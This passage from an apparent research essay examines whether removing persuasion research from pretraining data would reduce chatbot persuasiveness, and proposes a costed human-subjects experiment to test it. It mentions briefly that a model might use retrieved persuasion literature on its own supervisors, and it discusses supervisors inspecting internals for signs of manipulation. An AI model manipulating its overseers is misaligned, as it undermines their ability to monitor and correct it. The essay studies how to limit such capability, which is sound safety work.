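| Named techniques and trial results | The papers and anything that repeats them | Loss of many exact results and scripts, but few general rules |
| Evidence about the issue | Medical papers, news, reference works | Very little |
| Fluent argument | Almost any text in which people disagree or explain themselves | Very little |
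| Tendency to persuade | Advertising, opinion writing and later training | Very little |

**Named techniques and trial results** are the closest match to the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed. A good filter might leave a model unable to say which of 14 booster messages did best. The model could still be almost as persuasive, because most choices between messages make little difference, and telling chatbots to use named techniques did little to make them more persuasive in the political experiments.

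**Evidence** is also precise knowledge, and the medical experiment shows that a filter can remove it. But a filter that removes persuasion papers would leave the vaccine trials in the pretraining data.

**Fluent argument** is a skill, and the hypothesis doesn't directly cover skills. The attribution results are a reason to expect that removing one small field's documents would weaken this skill only slightly, except perhaps in a corpus containing only science.

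The tendency to persuade is a propensity, like toxicity. Removing 4chan posts made base models less toxic, so removing advertisements and angry opinion pieces might make a base model less inclined to try to persuade its readers. Removing health-communication papers would probably have less effect, because a paper about fear appeals mostly describes them, in the cautious style of a scientific article. A model trained on such papers would learn mainly to write similar papers. Later fine-tuning and preference training probably have much more influence on how often the finished chatbot tries to persuade.

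The toxicity results also suggest a possible drawback of removing research on influence. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal would require supervisors to inspect a scientific AI's internal activity for reasoning about people in general. If supervisors inspect it for signs of manipulation in the same way, they may find those signs more easily in a model with a clear concept of manipulation. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity, so this may not hold for manipulation. The drawback would also matter more for a developer who removed everything about influence than for one who removed a few thousand papers.

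### Stray passages and scattered hints

A filter that removes every health-communication paper still leaves text about the same subject in other documents. Medical text, for instance, was spread across most of Rathi and Radford's corpus. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, while 37% were more than one-tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. So document filtering missed a lot of medical text and removed a lot of other text.

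The small amounts of relevant text left after documents are removed can be enough for a model to learn from. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, and the model still learned some basic French. A paper on diabetes might likewise mention in passing that patients kept more appointments after a phone call, and a nursing handbook might explain how to respond to someone who refuses treatment.

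Token filtering suits this problem better, because it could remove the sentence about phone calls and keep the results for blood sugar. It might even let a developer keep the clinical half of a health-communication paper. But it needs accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a few made the filter much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing far more text and training larger models, but the models then learned everything else somewhat less well.

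A model may also work out a missing fact from indirect evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris, even though no training example had said so. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

A scientific corpus contains many hints of this kind about people. Trials report how many patients dropped out, what the researchers offered them, and how often staff contacted them. A model might infer from thousands of such reports that reminders and small payments keep people in a trial, even if its training data included no papers on persuasion. It is unknown whether current models draw such conclusions from ordinary pretraining, and this inference is much harder than finding a city from a set of distances.

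### Books and marketing guides that repeat the research

The best-known findings have also spread beyond journals. Robert Cialdini's popular book *Influence*, for example, explains how people respond to scarcity, favors and what others are doing. Business websites summarize such books, and advice on writing sales emails draws on those summaries. A filter for scientific papers would miss all of this text, which is often more practical than the original research.

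Suppose the papers contain 160 million tokens and popular accounts of the same findings contain another 160 million. A filter that catches 95% of the tokens in the papers and none in the popular accounts would remove 152 million of the 320 million tokens, or 47.5%. More than half of the text about the findings would remain in the training data.

This is a serious weakness if filtering persuasion resembles filtering other subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says that filtering fails when a developer has identified only half of the harmful samples. It discusses an alternative, which is to train the model so that knowledge of the unwanted subject collects in a chosen set of parameters, then delete those parameters. This can also remove what the model learned from unlabeled examples, because that knowledge tends to collect in the same parameters. With persuasion, however, the unlabeled examples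 would include much ordinary conversation, and deleting what the model learned from it might damage much more than its ability to persuade.

Popular accounts rarely print every message tested in a trial or report the ones that failed, so removing the papers could still remove comparisons between messages from the training data. How much less persuasive this would make a chatbot depends on how often those comparisons matter in a conversation.

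### Supplying the research in the prompt

Users can also supply a filtered model with the removed research. The biology models answered questions correctly when given the right summary, and the same would probably happen with research on persuasion. A short guide to motivational interviewing, for instance, fits easily into a prompt.

Following a guide is harder than answering a question from a summary, because the model has to apply the advice to a person who keeps raising new objections. A model that has learned to hold an ordinary conversation could probably do this to some extent, but one trained only on chemistry and genetics might understand the guide and still apply it badly.

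Search tools create the same problem without anyone intending it. Being able to look up papers would make a scientific AI much more useful, but it would also let the AI read the health-communication literature that its developer had left out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues say that a search tool may limit the harm a model adds, since a person could use the tool to find dangerous biology without the model's help. That is less reassuring for persuasion, because the worry is that the model itself will use what it finds on its supervisors.

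The developer could also block the papers in the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of this for biology, in which only trusted users get a model with access to a database of the sensitive material. A health department could then use a scientific AI to design a vaccination campaign, while everyone else used it without those papers. This would be easier to arrange if the developer ran the model on its own computers than if anyone could download it.

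### What developers filter today

O'Brien and colleagues found that by 2025 several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had publicly mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data filtering for Beam, an open model that the company trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Before training, Reflection removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and removed or blanked out personal information. It says future filtering will include detection designed for individual harms. The report rates the model's risk for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but has no separate rating for persuasion.

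Rathi and Radford give disinformation campaigns as an example of something models should not be able to help with, but tested their method on medicine. *Safety Pretraining* is more relevant to persuasion, because its refusal examples cover requests involving fraud, deception and disinformation. Those examples teach a model to decline such requests, which affects its propensity to help more than its capability.

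Filters that developers adopt for reasons unrelated to persuasion may already affect a model's persuasiveness more than removing health-communication papers would. A developer who uses FineWeb-Edu, for instance, removes thousands of times as much sales writing as there is text in the health-communication literature.

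## An experiment that could separate the three sources

The experiment below would train a chatbot on a corpus with persuasion research removed and then test the chatbot on people. The proposal is new, but most of its parts come from experiments that researchers have already run.

The closest existing study is by Dalmiere and colleagues, who tested successive stages of training on 835 people. But the three models they trained shared the same pretraining, and each later stage built on the earlier ones. To separate the effects of scientific papers, general text and human feedback, researchers would have to vary each independently.

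### Ten corpora

The researchers would train models of the same size, with the same settings and the same number of tokens, on six versions of an ordinary corpus:

- the full corpus
- without health-communication papers
- without any persuasion research, including the textbooks and marketing guides that retell it
- without an equal amount of unrelated science
- without advertising, opinion writing and debate
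- without persuasion research, advertising, opinion writing or debate

They would then repeat the first four versions with a corpus made only of science.

Removing unrelated science is a control, because losing any text might make a model slightly worse at everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough benefit even from text that developers would normally discard. If removing papers on soil chemistry lowers persuasiveness as much as removing persuasion research does, then the drop wasn't caused by losing the research's content about persuasion.

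The researchers would also have to replace the text they removed, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. When O'Brien and colleagues removed risky biology from the last part of training, they replaced it with documents that their keyword filter had flagged but their classifier had cleared, so the share of science stayed about the same. Replacing advertising, opinion and debate would be harder because there is so much of it. Under Wettig and colleagues' categories, product pages, spam, organizational news, essays and forums make up 32% of a web corpus. Replacing all of that with tutorials and reference pages could change a model's general ability, so the researchers should also run ordinary tests of language and knowledge on every model.

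### Two kinds of tuning

Each base model would become two chatbots, one with chat tuning alone and one with chat tuning followed by preference training. People should write the example conversations for chat tuning, because conversations written by ChatGPT would pass on habits that human raters had already rewarded. For preference training, raters would compare pairs of human-written answers to ordinary requests, and every model would train on the same comparisons.

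A reward model built from an ordinary chatbot could reintroduce the removed research, because the chatbot has already trained on those papers and the reward model's scores may favor the techniques in them. The researchers could instead build each reward model from the matching filtered base model, or use a method that doesn't need a reward model, like the one in Dalmiere's study.

### Measuring attitude change

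The experiment could measure persuasion as the UK political experiments did, by randomly assigning participants to a chatbot or a control group and collecting the same attitude ratings before and after. Each participant could have one conversation about a health topic, such as cancer screening, and one about another topic, such as public transport.

All the chatbots need to argue about the same topics, because some opinions are much easier to change than others. In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, the average change ranged from 0.017 for the effects of social media to 0.225 for statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico. Choosing people who disagree with the chatbot's position would also help, because they tend to change their minds more, and a larger effect makes it easier to notice if part of it is missing. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 percentage points (pp)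 among people who disagreed at first and 9.4 pp among everyone.

A science-only model might be less persuasive about public transport because its training text lacked facts about buses. Giving every model the same page of facts in some conversations would show how much of the difference in persuasiveness comes from missing facts.

People who leave early could also distort the results, especially if a dull chatbot drives away the participants it would have failed to persuade. In the UK experiments, 1.7% to 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a group. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming these people hadn't changed their minds, and the main results held.

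### Equal elicitation

A model trained on filtered text may seem unpersuasive only because it writes like a journal article. If a better prompt is enough to fix that, the filter has changed the model's habits and left its ability in place. These invented results show why the researchers should test each model both before and after elicitation:

| Model | Attitude change before elicitation | After elicitation |
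|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 6 pp | 9 pp |
| Filtered corpus, ability hidden | 3 pp | 9 pp |
| Filtered corpus, ability partly missing | 3 pp | 6 pp |

The two filtered models look identical in the first test, but the second shows that one of them can persuade people as well as the unfiltered model.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data received the same fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap between them but didn't close it.

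For chatbots, giving every model the same prompt isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how much chatbots raised the share of people who supported a position. They used either a plain instruction to persuade or the information instruction from the UK experiments:

| Chatbot | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
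|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |

GPT-4.1 did better than Grok 4 with one instruction and worse with the other. An experiment that used only the information instruction would have underestimated what GPT-4.1 could do.

The researchers should therefore give each model the same elicitation budget, for example 20 prompts to try, the same number of pilot participants, 12 candidate replies per turn and the same amount of light fine-tuning. In the final test, each model would use whatever worked best for it in the pilot. This test needs new participants, because the prompt that scores best out of 20 in a pilot does so partly by luck.

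Choosing among candidate replies raises the same problem as preference training. The reward model in the UK experiments was trained on participants' results, so using it could add knowledge that a filtered model lacked. That would fairly test what a determined user could do with the filtered model, but not what the model had learned. For the main comparison, the researchers should build the model that selects replies from the filtered model itself.

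### What each result would mean

This table applies to an ordinary corpus and to measurements taken after elicitation. Losses are relative to the model that had unrelated science removed from its training data or, for the larger removals, to a similar control.

| Explanation | Removing persuasion research | Removing advertising, opinion and debate | Adding preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn mainly from research | Large loss | Little or no loss | Little or no gain |
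| Models learn mainly from general text | Little or no loss | Large loss | Little or no gain |
| Models learn mainly from feedback | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Large gain with every corpus |
| Research and general text are redundant | Little loss, unless the general text is also missing | Little loss, unless the research is also missing | Either |
| Research and general text depend on each other | Large loss, but only if the general text is present | Large loss | Either |
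| Feedback can replace research | Loss with chat tuning alone, little after preference training | Either | Largest gain in models without research |

If a model learns something specific to health persuasion from health-communication papers, removing only those papers from its training data should reduce its persuasiveness more on health topics than on other topics. An equal loss on both would suggest that the model learns something more general from them.

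The corpus without either kind of text is there to detect redundancy:

interaction = loss from removing research when the general text is already gone − loss from removing research from the full corpus

In the invented example of overlapping sources near the beginning, removing the research reduces persuasion by 2 pp in the first case and 0.1 pp in the second, so the interaction is 2 − 0.1 = +1.9 pp. A positive number means each source can partly replace the other. In the example where the papers were useless without general text, the interaction is 0 − 2 = −2 pp.

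If removing advertising, opinion and debate from the training data changes little, a model might still have learned to persuade from other general text, such as novels or ordinary conversation. The science-only corpus excludes those too, but it also excludes so much else that a drop in persuasiveness would be harder to explain.

The gain from preference training could also reflect either a new ability or one the models already had. If chat-tuned models catch up after elicitation, preference training only brought out an existing ability. If the gap remains, either preference training probably taught the preference-trained models something new, or the elicitation wasn't good enough.

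### How many people

Several rows of the table predict little or no loss. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, because a small study will often find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. Dalmiere and colleagues note that finding no significant benefit from IPO, the last stage of their training, doesn't show that there was none.

An equivalence test requires the researchers to choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin. With 5% tests, both succeed when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The number of people needed is about:

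people per arm = 2 × σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's final attitudes after adjusting for their first ratings, and δ is the margin. The number 1.645 is the cutoff for a 5% one-sided test, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing both tests if the true difference is zero. With a standard deviation of 20 pp and a margin of 1 pp, each arm needs about 6,900 people. Halving the margin to 0.5 pp quadruples this to about 27,400.

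Published results suggest that 20 pp is a reasonable assumption:

- In the UK experiments, the 95% interval for the effect of personalization was 0.22 to 0.64 pp, based on roughly 91,000 conversations. An interval that narrow implies a standard deviation of about 16 pp at most.
- In the study of single messages by Hackenburg and colleagues, the fit of their statistical models implies about 30 pp, if about 19,500 people read an AI message. Those participants gave no first rating, so the researchers couldn't adjust for it.
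- *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that changes in a pilot had a standard deviation of 1.43 on a five-point scale, or 36% of the scale's range. The power calculation assumed that other information about participants would explain half of the variance, which would leave about 25 pp.

| Standard deviation | People per arm, 1 pp margin | People per arm, 0.5 pp margin |
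|---|---|---|
| 16 pp | 4,400 | 17,500 |
| 20 pp | 6,900 | 27,400 |
| 25 pp | 10,700 | 42,800 |
| 30 pp | 15,400 | 61,700 |

These numbers apply if removing the papers makes no difference. If removing them causes a loss of 0.3 pp, showing that the loss is under 1 pp takes about 10,100 people per arm, assuming a standard deviation of 20 pp.

Measuring an interaction is even harder because it compares two differences. To match the precision of a two-arm comparison, the experiment needs four arms with twice as many people in each.

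### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same corpus will differ slightly, because training starts from random weights and uses the documents in a random order. If the researchers train only one model per corpus, they can't tell whether a difference of 1 percentage point comes from the papers or from random variation in training. Recruiting more participants would make the measurements of those two models more precise, but it wouldn't show how much models trained on the same corpus vary.

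With several runs per corpus, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is:

standard error = √[2 × (τ² ÷ k + σ² ÷ N)]

Here τ is the standard deviation between runs, k is the number of runs per corpus, and N is the total number of people who talk to those models. A larger N shrinks only the second part.

Nobody appears to have measured τ for persuasion. The nearest figure comes from the single-message study, where the standard deviation between models of the same size was 0.98 pp (95% interval 0.11 to 1.77 pp). Those models came from different companies and corpora, so repeated runs on one corpus should differ less. If τ were 0.98 pp, the researchers would need about 17 runs per corpus to show equivalence within 1 pp, even with unlimited participants. If it were 0.3 pp, they would need four runs and about 11,100 people per corpus, or somewhat more because four runs give only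 a rough estimate of τ.

The researchers could reduce this variation by training the filtered and control models in matched pairs. Both models in a pair would start from the same random weights and train on their shared documents in the same order, so some of the chance effects would cancel out.

Testing too few messages has a similar effect. In the single-message study, the persuasiveness of messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 pp, and each model wrote only 30 messages. That alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 pp when comparing two models. Conversations largely avoid this problem because the chatbot writes new replies for every participant.

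### Cheaper substitutes

Training dozens of models and paying tens of thousands of people is expensive, so researchers will look for shortcuts.

Continued pretraining trains a finished base model further, with or without the persuasion papers. The base model has probably already been trained on those papers, so finding no difference would mean little. The stage of training can also change the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested removing text about AI while adding documents that describe well-behaved AI. Removing the text helped slightly in most settings, but not when the new documents were added during continued pretraining. A better shortcut would be to start with a science-only model that had never been trained on persuasion research, then train it on that research.

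Unlearning is meant to make a trained model forget a subject. It takes little compute, but it may only hide the ability, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo existing safeguards of this kind. Unlearning could also damage related skills that filtering would leave intact. Researchers could use O'Brien and colleagues' public models to check how closely unlearning matches the effects of filtering in biology before relying on it for persuasion.

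A language model could also judge which replies are persuasive. But an ordinary judge was trained on the persuasion literature, so it may rate a reply highly for using a well-known technique even if the technique doesn't work on people, which would favor the unfiltered models. Judges are more useful for checking whether replies make sense. In the single-message study, GPT-4's judgments of whether a message was readable, on topic and arguing for the correct side matched the researchers' 96% of the time.

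Simulated audiences go further and replace the participants. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes comparing simulated answers with real ones first, then adjusting the number of simulated people:

simulated people = human sample × λ ÷ (1 − |bias ÷ effect|)²

Here λ is the variance of the simulated answers divided by that of human answers. For example, if the bias is 0.2 pp, the effect is 6 pp and λ is 1.15, it takes 123 simulated people to replace 100 real ones. Simulated people are a much worse substitute when the effect is very small. If removing the papers caused a drop of only 0.2 pp, the bias would be as large as the effect, and the formula would require an infinite number of simulated people.

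The same example also claims equivalence too soon. It reports equivalence within 2 percentage points (p < 0.01), based on 123 simulated and 100 real people per condition. With the variance it gives, the standard error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the test couldn't produce that result even if the two averages were identical.

Probes are simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to detect whether a listener had been persuaded, using about 100 conversations per category written by GPT-4o. They then applied the probes to a small Llama model's activity as it processed other conversations. In one conversation where someone refused to give to charity, the probe correctly detected the refusal, but its estimate of success rose again when the two people exchanged polite goodbyes.

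These probes detect signs of persuasion in a transcript, so they still need a real listener. A probe could instead look for the concept of persuasion inside a filtered model, but finding it wouldn't show that the model can persuade anyone. Probes may be most useful for finding the point in a conversation where people change their minds.

All of these substitutes could help researchers choose prompts or discard broken models, but none could replace the final test on people.

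### Cost and feasibility

The filtering is practical. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole corpus in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The training costs below are rough estimates, starting with a model the size of O'Brien's. They assume that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour. The first two attitude changes are extrapolations from Llama 3.1 8B, using the gain of 1.83 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation that Hackenburg and colleagues found for chat-tuned models.

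| Model | Cost of one training run | Attitude change in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | $40,000 | About 3.2 pp |
| 8 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | $170,000 | About 4.3 pp |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15.6 trillion tokens | $1.3 million | 5.9 pp (measured) |

The cheapest models may not be persuasive enough for a useful test. A margin of 1 pp is almost a third of a 3.2 pp effect, so a model could lose a quarter of its persuasiveness and the researchers might still call the result equivalent. They would need either a smaller margin and many more participants, or a more persuasive model.

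Running every combination at once would be excessive. Ten corpora, two kinds of tuning, two stages of elicitation and two topics make 80 combinations. At 6,900 people each, they would require 552,000 conversations, not counting the control group or repeated training runs.

A sensible first stage would compare removing all persuasion research with removing unrelated science, in both the ordinary and the science-only corpus. It would test only chat-tuned models, after elicitation, and only on health topics. If removing all the research makes no difference, removing the health-communication papers alone probably won't either. Four training runs on each of the four filtered corpora would produce 16 models, at a total cost of about $640,000 at the smallest size or $2.7 million at the middle one. Paying participants for the 44,400 conversations would cost about £89,000, assuming 15 minutes each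 at £8 an hour, the rate in the single-message study. Platform fees and elicitation would add to this.

That is a lot for a university group but affordable for a large AI company or a government institute. Finding enough scientific text might be harder than paying for the chips. Galactica's corpus had 106 billion tokens, so training a science-only model on 550 billion tokens would take about five passes through a corpus of that size.

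Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text had a stronger effect as models grew, so a small model might show no loss where a large one would. Training models of a few sizes and checking whether the loss grows would help, but it would multiply the cost again.

Researchers could begin with a much cheaper trial, using the models O'Brien and colleagues have released, which were trained with and without filtering out biology text. These models have had no formal chat tuning, so researchers would need to chat-tune them before measuring their persuasiveness. The results would show whether models of this size can persuade people at all, and roughly how much persuasiveness varies between models when the missing text has little to do with persuasion.
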